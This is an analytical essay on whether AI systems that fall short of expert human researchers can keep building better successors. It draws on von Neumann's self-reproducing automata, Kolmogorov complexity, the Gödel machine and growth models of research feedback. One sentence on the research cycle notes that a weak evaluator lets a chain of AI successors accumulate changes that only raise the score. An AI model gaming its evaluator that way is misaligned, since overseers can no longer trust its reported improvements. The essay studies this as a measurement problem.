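# Can AI systems that fall short of human researchers keep building better successors?

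## The question and what would count as an answer

Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also increases the ability to improve further. In artificial intelligence, it usually means a chain of systems in which each helps build a more capable successor. A successor can differ from its parent in its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its harness (the code, prompts, tools and memory around a language model that turn it into an agent), or the process that trains it. AI companies already give much of this work to their own systems. The question is how good a system has to be to keep such a chain going. A system that is still worse than expert human researchers might be good enough, or its chain might stall after a few successors.

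The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. In a 1965 passage quoted at the start of Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

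Good's argument depends on the machine being better at design than the people who built it. Suppose machine M is the best that people could build. If M is better at design than they are, it can presumably design something better than M. If M is worse at design than they are, the argument doesn't show whether M can improve on itself. It might, because it starts from the finished machine and needs only one change that helps, just as many mechanics can tune an engine they could never have designed. It might also find two or three such changes and then no more. Even for an ultraintelligent machine, Good's argument doesn't establish how large the later gains would be.

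### One turn of the cycle

Building a successor takes roughly seven steps. Suppose a team wants its coding agent to do better on long jobs.

1. Choose a direction: the agent loses track of earlier decisions, and that is worth a month of work.
2. Propose a change, say a new way of storing notes between steps.
3. Implement it in code.
4. Run the experiment, old version against new, on the same jobs.
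5. Judge the result. Is the difference real, and did the test measure what the team cares about?
6. Keep the change or throw it away.
7. Train or deploy the new version, which becomes the starting point for the next turn.

Judging needs an evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person, to decide whether one version is better than another. A bad evaluator can ruin the whole cycle even when every other step goes well, because the chain then accumulates changes that only raise the score. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent revises its own procedure for choosing revisions, and trial cycles then test whether the new procedure yields better systems. Revising that procedure is what makes improvement recursive in the strict sense, since an agent with better notes is a better product but may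 not be better at building agents.

People still have specific roles in this cycle. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test ideas. People set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar division of work in *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers supplied the goal but no longer had to supply the method. In one project Claude-based agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

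So the human share of the work has shrunk mostly in the middle of the cycle and much less in choosing and judging. As long as people do those two steps, a chain of successors that keeps going shows what AI and people can do together, but does not directly show what the AI could do alone.

### Below human at what?

Here, a below-human AI system is one that falls short of expert human researchers in at least one ability needed to build a successor, however strong it is in others. The definition refers to separate abilities because AI systems are stronger in some than in others. Irving John Good had already noticed a similar split. In a remark collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and humans the advantage in imagination.

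In late 2026, AI agents given a fixed goal and a score can outdo skilled people at work that is clearly not routine calculation. The safety project in which Claude-based agents designed every experiment tested how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97 per cent, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Agents are weaker at research judgement, the ability to choose which questions and experiments to pursue and to tell when to abandon them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering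 unaided, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Those agents used mid-2026 models, and newer ones exist, so agents' judgement may now be closer to that of human researchers.

Differences in evaluation probably explain part of why agents did so well on one research problem and so badly on two others. The supervision project had a score that showed whether an attempt had worked, but no such score exists for whether a question was worth a month of work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) divides the difficulty of setting research directions into two problems: choosing what deserves evaluation, and then verifying that a result is good. Better checkers help with verification but do little to help with the choice.

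A single score hides the differences between a system's abilities. Two systems could have the same average even though one codes superbly and judges badly, while the other has the opposite strengths. In a loop with a trustworthy test suite that is easy to run, the strong coder will do fine because the tests make up for its poor judgment. Without them, it may go off course for weeks. Any minimum competence therefore depends on the loop, because the system does not have to supply what the evaluator, the budget or the people in the loop already provide.

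Anthropic thinks strength in one step can go quite far to make up for weakness in another. It describes most progress in AI as incremental work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Its models are already very fast at that kind of work. On a recurring test in which a model has to speed up some training code, the average result rose from about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Salvaggio objects that these are gains on tasks a program can grade, and that they don't imply progress in the other things a self-improving system would need. Each seems right about a different kind of loop. Trying everything is a workable substitute for judgement when a trial costs a few dollars and the score can be trusted, but a full training run of a large model doesn't meet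 either condition very well.

AI systems may also be able to do research without humans before they can match them. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) uses "adequacy" for the point at which AI systems can just barely produce output in a field with no humans at all, even though removing the humans would still be catastrophic for output. Full automation of AI research, in Cotra's definition, comes much later, when the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. A system between those two points falls short of human researchers but can still make progress on a successor by itself, though perhaps not indefinitely.

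### Four claims that travel under one name

Much of the confusion about recursive self-improvement comes from running these together:

1. AI helps AI research.
2. AI does all of AI research.
3. Each generation improves the next by more than the last one did.
4. Capability grows without limit.

AI's contribution to AI research is hard to dispute by now. METR, an outside evaluation group, had access to company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as over the year before, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. (Cotra is a colleague of the METR team but did not work on the study.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found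 most informative, so outsiders cannot fully follow the reasoning.

People could remain indispensable even with help on that scale. Research at a laboratory with no people in it could also slow down rather than accelerate, if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Cotra describes a milder version of this for the present, half-automated case. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Progress could also accelerate without full automation. Anthropic considers this the most likely near future, with people still setting directions and judging results while the efficiency gains compound. Growth models address the question of what would let progress speed up through AI's contribution alone, with human labour and computing power held fixed.

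Unlimited growth also doesn't require acceleration. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on keep shrinking, but their sum eventually exceeds any number, whereas the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never reaches 2. Diminishing returns therefore don't by themselves imply a ceiling. Acceleration doesn't guarantee unlimited growth either, because a chain of successors could accelerate for ten generations and then reach a physical limit.

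The question of minimum competence is whether AI systems that fall short of human researchers can keep building better successors. Improvement is open-ended if it continues over many generations without settling at a ceiling, even if it is slow. It doesn't have to continue forever to be important. It has reached a plateau when further rounds of the same process bring little or no gain.

The literature defines its terms inconsistently. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of AI research. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who meant self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve, rather than only performance on tasks. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) require only that each accepted rewrite of an agent becomes the version edited in the next round.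 The agent doing the rewriting did not change in their main experiment, so Yudkowsky's definition would not cover that run. "Open-ended" has a second meaning too, and Chen, Wang and Qu reserve it for loops that also change their own criteria of improvement.

### Why the first few rounds say so little

Three hypothetical loops each start from a score of 100 and gain 10 points in the first round. In the steady loop, every later gain is also 10 points. In the converging loop, each gain is 90% of the previous one, and in the accelerating loop, each is 110% of the previous one.

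| Score after round | Steady | Converging | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 119 | 121 |
| 3 | 130 | 127.1 | 133.1 |
| 10 | 200 | 165.1 | 259.4 |
| 50 | 600 | 199.5 | 11,739 |

The converging loop can never pass 200. After three rounds, it is about 3 points behind the steady loop, and the accelerating loop is about 3 points ahead. These gaps are too small to detect on a benchmark with an error of a few points. Many published experiments stop after about three rounds.

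Whether each generation improves the next "by more" depends partly on which index one picks, because capability has no agreed unit. The accelerating loop grows by exactly ten per cent a round, so it curves upward on a linear scale but is a straight line on a logarithmic one, and somebody could fairly call it steady. A true plateau looks flat on both scales.

Even a loop that improves nothing may show a rising score. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes a loop that tests a series of worthless proposals on a noisy development test and accepts each one that beats the current best. If the errors are independent, 99 proposals yield about four accepted "improvements" on average. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the reported gain is about two and a half standard deviations of the noise, although the true gain is zero. The remedy is to audit the result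 on tasks not used in the selection, with a grader that does not share the first grader's biases.

### What would show a minimum

A loop that fails with a weak system making the improvements but succeeds with a stronger one would be evidence that the improving system needs some minimum competence. Everything else has to stay the same, including the starting version, the budget, the evaluator and the amount of human help.

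A single chain of successors can't show whether the improver is getting better, because the improver and the system it improves change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example in which two starting versions, A and B, both score zero, but any improver would gain 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If an earlier improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks better by 0.7 even though the two are equally good. The same confusion can hide real progress when a better improver works on a system that is already close to its ceiling. Their swap test avoids this by giving both improvers the same starting version and the same budget, then auditing the successors each produces. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that this is harder in practice when the improver's knowledge is stored in its weights. An experimenter can restore an old memory file and leave the rest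 alone, but restoring old weights may also change the system being improved.

To look for a minimum level of competence, one would run this comparison with increasingly competent improvers and let each chain continue for many rounds. If every chain reaches a plateau and stronger systems reach higher ones, competence matters by degrees and there is no threshold in the range tested. If there is a threshold, chains below it would stall early, while those above it would keep going for as long as they are funded. John von Neumann suspected that machines that build machines face such a threshold. The weaker systems' chains may also keep going, but slowly.

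A weak system that finds no improvements in a hundred proposals might find some in ten thousand, so the experimenter should raise the budget before declaring it incapable. If a minimum capability level still appears, it applies only to the loop and evaluator tested. Success is easier to interpret, because a single below-human system whose chain of successors kept improving for many generations without human help would refute the view that expert-level ability is necessary, while no number of stalled chains could prove that view as conclusively.

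Comparisons of this quality are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, only 4 compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and on the same budget. Srikanth and colleagues tried a similar test by replacing the human-built agent that ran their loop with one the loop had discovered. The new agent kept producing improvements that the loop accepted. But noise accumulated across the two nested loops and further runs cost too much, so they could not tell whether it was a better improver than the agent it replaced.

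## Logical arguments for a minimum complexity

### Von Neumann's critical size

Von Neumann's suspicion about machines that build machines grew out of a puzzle he presented in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks edited the lectures for von Neumann's posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. Von Neumann reasoned that any automaton that makes another must contain a complete description of it, plus rules for assembling it, so the maker should be the more complicated of the two. Yet today's organisms descend from far simpler ones, which cannot have contained any description of what came later. The two arguments contradict each other, though each seems obvious in the right frame of mind.

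Von Neumann concluded that below some minimum number of parts, complication is "degenerative", meaning that an automaton can build only automata simpler than itself. Above that minimum, an automaton can build others as complex as itself or more so, and construction can become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each generation producing more capable machines than the last. By complication he meant how difficult a machine's tasks are, rather than how intricate the machine is. He admitted that the concept was vague, but thought the claim would probably hold even under the crudest measure, a count of parts. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for automata built from one or two dozen simple kinds of part, but said he had no good estimate.

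The minimum number of parts depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned that choosing parts as capable as whole organisms removes the problem by definition, while starting from atoms leaves too much chemistry to work through. His later model used a grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, one machine and its instructions would fill about 200,000 cells. An AI system that can use a compiler, a training library and a data centre is building with very large parts, so counts like von Neumann's don't apply to it.

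### A constructor, a copier and a description

To show that construction need not be degenerative, von Neumann designed a machine that builds machines like itself. It has three working units. The constructor, A, reads a coded description of any machine X and assembles X from loose parts. The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off. They work from a description of X, written φ(X), which is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. Given φ(X), the machine does the following:

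1. C starts B, which copies the description.
2. C starts A, which builds X from one copy and uses up that copy in the process.
3. C attaches another copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

If X is the machine A + B + C itself, the result is a second A + B + C with its own description attached, and it can build another in the same way. Burks points out that if B makes only two copies of the description, the parent ends up without one, so B should make three.

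Von Neumann defined A, B and C to work for any X before choosing X, so the construction isn't circular. It also avoids an infinite regress, because φ describes only the machine, and B copies φ for the offspring. If φ had to describe itself as well, it would need to contain a description of that description, and so on. The same text is therefore used twice, once as instructions to follow and once as symbols to copy without interpreting them.

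Copying alone would not solve the puzzle, since the offspring is only as complex as the parent. Von Neumann therefore added a further device, D, which can be anything and which the machine carries along. Suppose one element changes at random. If the change is in the machine's body, the offspring does not inherit it, because A builds the offspring from the description. Such a change usually stops the machine reproducing if it damages A, B or C. If the change is in the description, A builds the altered version and B copies the altered text, so the offspring has the change and passes it on. A change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the next generation sterile. A change to the description of D produces a working machine with a new device, D′, which all its descendants inherit. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, turns this into a test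 for telling an object's code from its machine. The code is the part whose changes the offspring inherit, and the machine is the part that the code rebuilds.

D′ may be larger or more capable than D, even though the parent contained no design for it before the accident, so a maker can be simpler than what it makes. The constructor can read any description, so it doesn't need to be extended when descriptions get longer. *From Idea to Reality* quotes Freeman Dyson, who saw the same pattern in biology, where evolution extends the genetic instructions without changing the basic biochemical machinery.

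The design doesn't prove the threshold claim. It shows that one fairly large machine can build machines as complex as itself, and that nothing in logic prevents it from building more complex ones, but it doesn't show that smaller machines can't do the same. In a manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann conceded that he could not prove his constructions optimal or his assumptions minimal, so the existence of a critical size remained a conjecture. He also hadn't shown that construction above that size could become "explosive". In the manuscript, he asked whether construction can progress to more complicated and more efficient types, and he expected only a partial answer because nobody had defined efficiency well enough. The review *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) points out that a machine that can inherit mutations need not evolve, and that nothing in von Neumann's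 model produces mutations.

### What he wanted the machine for

Self-copying alone requires very little complexity. In a grid where a cell switches on whenever one of its neighbours is on, a single lit cell "reproduces" until it fills the grid. McMullin's *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* reviews several attempts to rule out such trivial cases. Burks required that the self-reproducing machine also be a general-purpose computer, but in 1973 Herman met that requirement by combining a computer with the same crystal-like spreading. In 1984 Langton required a description that the machine both copies and decodes. His small loop of cells meets this requirement, but McMullin still considers the loop trivial.

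Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, argues that von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection, and regarded mere replication as something crystals do. The minimum for self-copying alone would be close to zero. McMullin describes the problem as how machines can build more complex machines in a general and open-ended way. He thinks a solution would be a family of self-reproducing machines, from simple to very complex, with mutations leading from one to another. Von Neumann's lectures support this reading, since he excludes crystals by requiring inheritable mutations. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he also wanted automata complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and saw evolution as a way to get them.

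If Rocha and McMullin are right, a system passes the threshold when it can make a change, keep it and build on it, whether or not it understands the change. Von Neumann's automaton has no research judgement, yet its successors can become more complex than it is, given enough accidental changes and some way for the better ones to survive. His work is therefore hard to cite for the view that a chain of successors must start with an expert. It also doesn't support the expectation that the chain will progress quickly, because most of the accidental changes are lethal.

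### Turing's pile

Alan Turing described a different critical size in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), comparing ideas to neutrons entering a nuclear pile. A neutron sets off a disturbance that dies away if the pile is too small, but keeps growing until it destroys the pile if the pile is large enough. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them prompts, on average, less than one idea in reply, and that a few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

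If each idea prompts m further ideas on average, and m is below 1, one idea from outside leads to an expected total of 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) ideas, counting itself. That is 2 ideas at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. Once m reaches 1, the expected total is infinite. A machine just below this threshold would be hard to distinguish from one above it, because at m = 0.99 the fiftieth round still produces about 60 per cent as many ideas as the first. It would also be very useful. At m = 0.9, it would multiply the output of people who kept supplying ideas tenfold, although it could not keep producing ideas indefinitely without them.

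Turing offered this as a simile and had no measurements of m for anyone. Still, his guess that most human minds are subcritical affects what reaching "human level" would guarantee. If he was right, science may keep going because an idea that leads one researcher no further prompts several new ideas in others. The critical size would then apply to the research community, and comparing one AI system with one researcher could lead us to overestimate or underestimate AI systems' ability to sustain progress.

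### Counting generations

*On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems* (Menezes and Kabamba, 2008) reports that a literature survey found no value for von Neumann's threshold published in the sixty years after he proposed it. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) supplies one by replacing "complication" with something countable. In this theory, a machine is anything that can turn a resource into a product, which may be another machine. Let M₀ be the set of all machines, M₁ the set of machines that can produce a machine, M₂ the set of machines that can produce a member of M₁, and so on. A machine in Mᵢ but not in Mᵢ₊₁ has generation rank i.

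A machine's rank is the number of generations of machines it can start. A toaster can't make machines, so its rank is 0. A factory that can make toasters and no other machines has rank 1, and a plant that can build only such factories has rank 2. Almost by definition, a machine's offspring have a lower rank than it does, so rank can only fall from one generation to the next. If a machine of rank 2 could build another machine of rank 2, it would start three generations, so its own rank would be at least 3.

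The exceptions are machines whose line of descent need never end, which belong to every one of the sets. If there are only finitely many machines, an endless line must eventually repeat a machine, so it leads into a cycle. The threshold is the rank of the machines that can have endless lines. The theorem is that a machine can avoid degenerate offspring if and only if its rank meets the threshold. Even then, it may also produce offspring below the threshold, whose descendants can't reach it.

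An example adapted from *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (Gitik, 2018) shows that the ability to keep building successors has little to do with size. Let each function "build" its derivative, and count zero as no machine. Then t³ builds 3t², which builds 6t, which builds 6, which builds nothing, so t³ has rank 3. The function eᵗ builds itself forever. An observer who watched t¹⁰⁰⁰ for 900 generations would see every function build another, but the line would end after 100 more generations.

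In *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) applied the theory to a simulated robot arm that picks up and places the parts of another arm. Small placement errors grew from one generation to the next until a copy fell outside the allowed tolerance and reproduction failed. When the arm could sense and correct its errors, reproduction succeeded. The computed thresholds agreed with the simulation in both cases. In a chain of AI systems, error correction depends largely on the evaluator.

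The theorem formalizes the degenerative half of von Neumann's claim but not the explosive half. A machine that makes endless exact copies of itself meets the threshold, although no copy improves on the original. Rank also depends on the available resources. If they include a finished training pipeline, a short script that starts the pipeline and passes on a copy of itself has full rank. An AI system well below expert level could easily meet this kind of threshold, but that would be little evidence that its successors get better.

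### Can a program write something more complex than itself?

The intuition that a maker must exceed its product has a modern form based on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

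Suppose a program p runs without any input and outputs a successor p′. Then "run p" is already a description of p′, so

K(p′) ≤ K(p) + c,

where the constant c depends on the programming language and not on p. Perhaps the chain could still gain c bits in every generation? It can't, because the starting program p₀ and the number n together determine the nth descendant pₙ. That gives a much tighter limit:

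K(pₙ) ≤ K(p₀) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c′.

After a million generations, the terms in n add up to about 29 bits, less than four letters of ordinary text. The objection is correct in the sense that a closed, deterministic program can add hardly any information to its descendants, however many there are.

Real systems are seldom closed, however. Doubrovinski states that when a fixed computation also reads outside data y, the result's complexity can exceed the parent's by no more than a constant *given y*, meaning that the data's own complexity isn't counted. If it is counted, the limit becomes roughly K(p) + K(y), the parent's complexity plus the data's. A gigabyte of measurements can therefore raise the limit by up to eight billion bits. The bound then rules out only a successor with information that was in neither its parent nor the data.

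Random variation gets around the bound too, since coin tosses are also outside data. A thousand tosses add about a thousand bits of noise, and selection can make some of them useful. If an evaluator picks the best of 1,024 variants, 10 bits are enough to record its choice, so each such selection can add at most 10 bits about what the evaluator rewards. These small gains can accumulate until the evaluator no longer distinguishes better variants from worse ones. Von Neumann's mutating automata would have to grow in complexity this way.

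The bound still holds for long computations, but they show why it matters so little for capability. A program that plays chess by searching every possible continuation to the end fits on a few pages. Given an impossibly long time, it could write out a table of the best move in every position. The table would be astronomically large, but its Kolmogorov complexity would be at most the length of the program plus a constant. Anyone with the table could play perfect chess immediately, while the program would not finish choosing its first move in any practical amount of time. A successor that can immediately use what its parent could only work out slowly is more capable, without being more complex in Kolmogorov's sense.

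A program's complexity can also rise without the program improving, as when random digits are added to its files. Von Neumann defined complication by what a machine can do, and the length of its description is a poor measure of that. The logician Kurt Gödel gives the extreme case in a comment printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. A universal Turing machine has a short description, but no procedure can predict its behaviour in general, so a complete account of that behaviour would have to list infinitely many cases.

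### Introspection as a threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a threshold of von Neumann's kind for AI systems. A system can sustain recursive self-improvement without people, they suggest, only if it is capable of introspection, by which they mean simulating its own operation well enough to find and repair its faults. They have nothing like consciousness in mind. Their mathematics starts from programs that print their own text, such as this line of Python:

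```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text between the outer quotation marks is a template. The last instruction fills in the template with its own text. `%r` inserts that text with its quotation marks, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign. The output matches the program character for character. As in von Neumann's machine, the same description serves both as instructions for the output and as material to copy into it.

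A small change gives a program whose output differs from itself:

```
n = 1; s = 'n = %d; s = %r; print(s %% (n + 1, s))'; print(s % (n + 1, s))
```

A one-line program with n = 1 prints the same line with n = 2, and that program prints one with n = 3. The millionth descendant differs from the original only in its value of n, which has seven digits. The Kolmogorov bound allows this kind of growth.

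Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises the trick. For any computable rule f that turns every program into some program, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns a text into a program that prints that text, e is a program that prints itself. Zhang and colleagues choose a rule that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the record of the simulation and outputs a modified version of the program. The theorem guarantees a program that does this to its own code. Its output can do the same, as long as the modification leaves the code for these steps intact.

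They prove that an introspective program can reach any other program through a finite series of self-modifications. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that steps through all possible texts until it finds the desired one, so it does not establish unlimited potential. They also prove that a finite program able to make any chosen edit to itself, with no outside source for its own code, must contain a description of itself and the means to expand that description. Finally, they show that no general procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement, so their programs evaluate only a limited simulation.

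None of these theorems is about improvement. Zhang and colleagues state the threshold as a conjecture, and add that crossing it would not guarantee rising performance, which also depends on the evaluator and on how the system chooses its changes. They interpret a survey of experiments, in which models show partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves, as evidence that today's language models fall below the threshold. They also note that many self-improvement loops level off after a few rounds. But they name another cause for this, the loss of variety when models train on the output of earlier models, and say it would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. So the levelling-off is weak evidence for an introspection threshold.

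#### The Gödel machine

Zhang and colleagues prove that their program matches a well-known ideal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, rewrite for rewrite, if its evaluator is replaced with one that checks proofs and its modifier with one that searches for them. The Gödel machine works on its ordinary tasks while a second component searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and what it may assume about its environment. It may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but only once it has proved that switching to the new code now has a higher expected payoff than searching further. Searching further includes every alternative that the searcher might find later, so each rewrite is the best available choice and not merely an improvement. This guarantee requires consistent axioms and a goal that can be stated formally.

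The Gödel machine needs almost no skill at the start, which makes it a useful limiting case for the question of minimum competence. Its searcher can work mechanically through possible proof techniques, giving priority to shorter ones, and a flawless evaluator makes up for the searcher's lack of judgement. A mediocre program could in principle begin a chain of guaranteed improvements, but it might run for longer than the age of the universe without finding the first. It's also hard to see how anyone could prove in advance that, say, a new way of storing notes will help a coding agent. The practical systems named after the Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs.

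#### Three problems with the analogy

Self-description is unlikely to be the missing competence, because it takes very little code. The first line of Python above has 41 characters and contains a complete description of itself. With a simulator, a trivial evaluator and a trivial modifier added, it would still be a program of modest length, and it would meet the formal definition of introspection without being good at anything. The difficult parts are a good evaluator and a good source of changes, and the construction assumes both.

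Zhang and colleagues' result about self-description also applies only to systems that receive no outside copy of their own code. They acknowledge this, and reply that a system with such a copy isn't autonomous because it depends on external scaffolding. This is a demanding notion of autonomy. A coding agent can open the files of its own harness as easily as any other file. It needs the file system to do this, but it doesn't need a human researcher, which is the kind of dependence that matters for this question.

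Zhang and colleagues' treatment of chance is harder to defend. Their result excludes random changes, and they equate undirected change with von Neumann's degenerative region below the threshold. But in von Neumann's lectures, a machine above the threshold gains new devices to pass on through random changes to its description, as Zhang and colleagues correctly explain earlier in the same paper. If blind variation and selection can keep a chain of machines improving, then introspection may make improvement much more efficient, but it can't be necessary.

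### Training a successor instead of editing oneself

The argument that a system needs a full description of itself to build a successor looks weakest for training, which produces most successors in AI. Developers cannot write down a large model's weights beforehand. They write the training code and choose the settings and data, and a few thousand lines of code can then yield billions of weights. An AI system that improves the code, settings or data can contribute to a better successor without describing its own weights, just as human researchers do without describing their own neurons.

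Von Neumann thought it better, at first, for the description to list the steps for building a machine than to list its pieces and how they fit together. He also remarked that a gene probably doesn't need to describe the whole organism, because it acts inside another organism, where a few cues may be enough. A training recipe can likewise be incomplete, because the data and the hardware supply most of what is needed to produce the model.

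Zhang and colleagues partly concede the point. They say that a system that modifies its own model should have an adequate description of its parameters, though not necessarily a literal copy of every weight. A training recipe that includes the data and the random seed can in principle regenerate the weights, so it might count as an adequate description. If it does, any AI system with access to its developer's code and data already has the self-description they ask for. Otherwise, they have not shown why a system that trains its successor from scratch would need more than the recipe.

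A system with limited knowledge of itself can't predict from the training recipe how a new mixture of data will affect the finished model. It has to train and test models, often small ones whose results may not carry over to large ones. Better self-knowledge would make some of these trials unnecessary. Without it, the system needs a larger budget and a more reliable evaluator, but both can come from outside the system.

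The source of the training data also matters. If the parent writes all of it and nobody checks it, the successor is determined by the recipe, the parent and some random numbers. By the Kolmogorov argument, any information in the successor beyond what the recipe and the parent contain is then noise. The successor could still be better, just as the chess table is better than the program that wrote it. The parent might compute for hours on each problem, and the successor could learn to give the same answers in seconds. It would learn the parent's mistakes just as readily, unless a proof checker, an experiment or some other outside test caught them.

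## Growth models: a threshold in the feedback, not in the machine

A chain of AI systems could stall even if every system in it were a good researcher, because the remaining improvements get harder to find. It might also keep going with mediocre systems if each improvement made the next one much easier. Economists have long studied this balance with models of technological growth, and several recent models do the same for AI research. Most of these contain a threshold in how strongly improvements feed back into further research. The strength of that feedback depends only partly on the AI system's ability.

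### Diminishing returns

The usual starting point is an equation from the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of a technology, here the quality of AI software, and let E be the research effort that people or machines put into it. Then A grows at the rate

dA/dt = c · E^p · A^(1−q),

where c is a constant. The exponent p, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually achieve less than twice as much. The exponent q measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, c · E^p · A^(−q). If effort stays constant and q is above zero, growth slows down, which is why research fields have to keep adding people to maintain their pace.

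With AI researchers, A also affects E. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If these do all the research, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(p−q), which rises with A if p is greater than q and falls if p is smaller. The ratio r = p/q, called the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1.

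In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) work out what different values of r would mean. Leaving out duplicated work, they find that each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month and r = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and doublings keep getting faster until physical limits bring r down. If r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Eth and Davidson call this second case a "fizzle", though software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. If r stayed at 0.7, the doublings would keep slowing but never stop, and the twentieth would take about 23 years.

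To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Eth and Davidson cite central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for computer chess. After allowing for gains that such figures miss, they guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. But software improved while computing power was growing quickly, so they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. The evidence doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1.

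Eth and Davidson's analysis begins once AI can replace any researcher who works remotely. Even then, acceleration isn't guaranteed. To find out whether acceleration requires AI to match human researchers, we need models in which AI does only part of the work.

### A reproduction number for improvements

A disease spreads if each case infects more than one other person on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI research. It uses four quantities:

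- x is research capability. It tracks the falling cost of a fixed set of tasks on a logarithmic scale, so a rise of 0.1 means that costs have fallen by about 10 per cent.
- a is the recursive gain, or how strongly a rise in x would raise the productivity of later research if none of the benefit got lost on the way.
- χ (chi) is the share of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the successor.
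- σ (sigma) is the rate at which research gets harder as x rises.

The reproduction number is

R = χa / σ.

The reason for the threshold at 1 is easiest to see if we ignore delays. The speed of progress is then the product of three things: a baseline set by money, staff and computers; the ease of finding further improvements; and the boost from AI's help. When x rises by a small amount h, the boost is multiplied by e^(χah) and the ease by e^(−σh), so progress speeds up if χa is greater than σ. The baseline doesn't affect this comparison, so a company that doubles its budget moves faster without changing R.

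For example, if a = 3, σ = 2 and χ = 0.5, then R = 0.75. If x rises by 0.1, AI's help raises research productivity by 16 per cent, but improvements become harder to find, which lowers it by 18 per cent. Overall, progress slows by about 5 per cent. Now suppose the laboratory gets better at checking and adopting what its AI produces, so that χ rises to 0.8 with no change in the AI's capability. R is then 1.2, and the same rise in x speeds progress up by about 4 per cent.

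This is why the threshold doesn't correspond to any particular capability level. A below-human system can be above it if people cover its weaknesses efficiently, while an expert-level system can be below it if research is getting harder very quickly or the laboratory wastes most of its work. Capability still matters, because better systems will probably have a higher a and χ. But Burtsev counts the human researchers as part of the loop, so a value above 1 doesn't show that the AI could continue without them.

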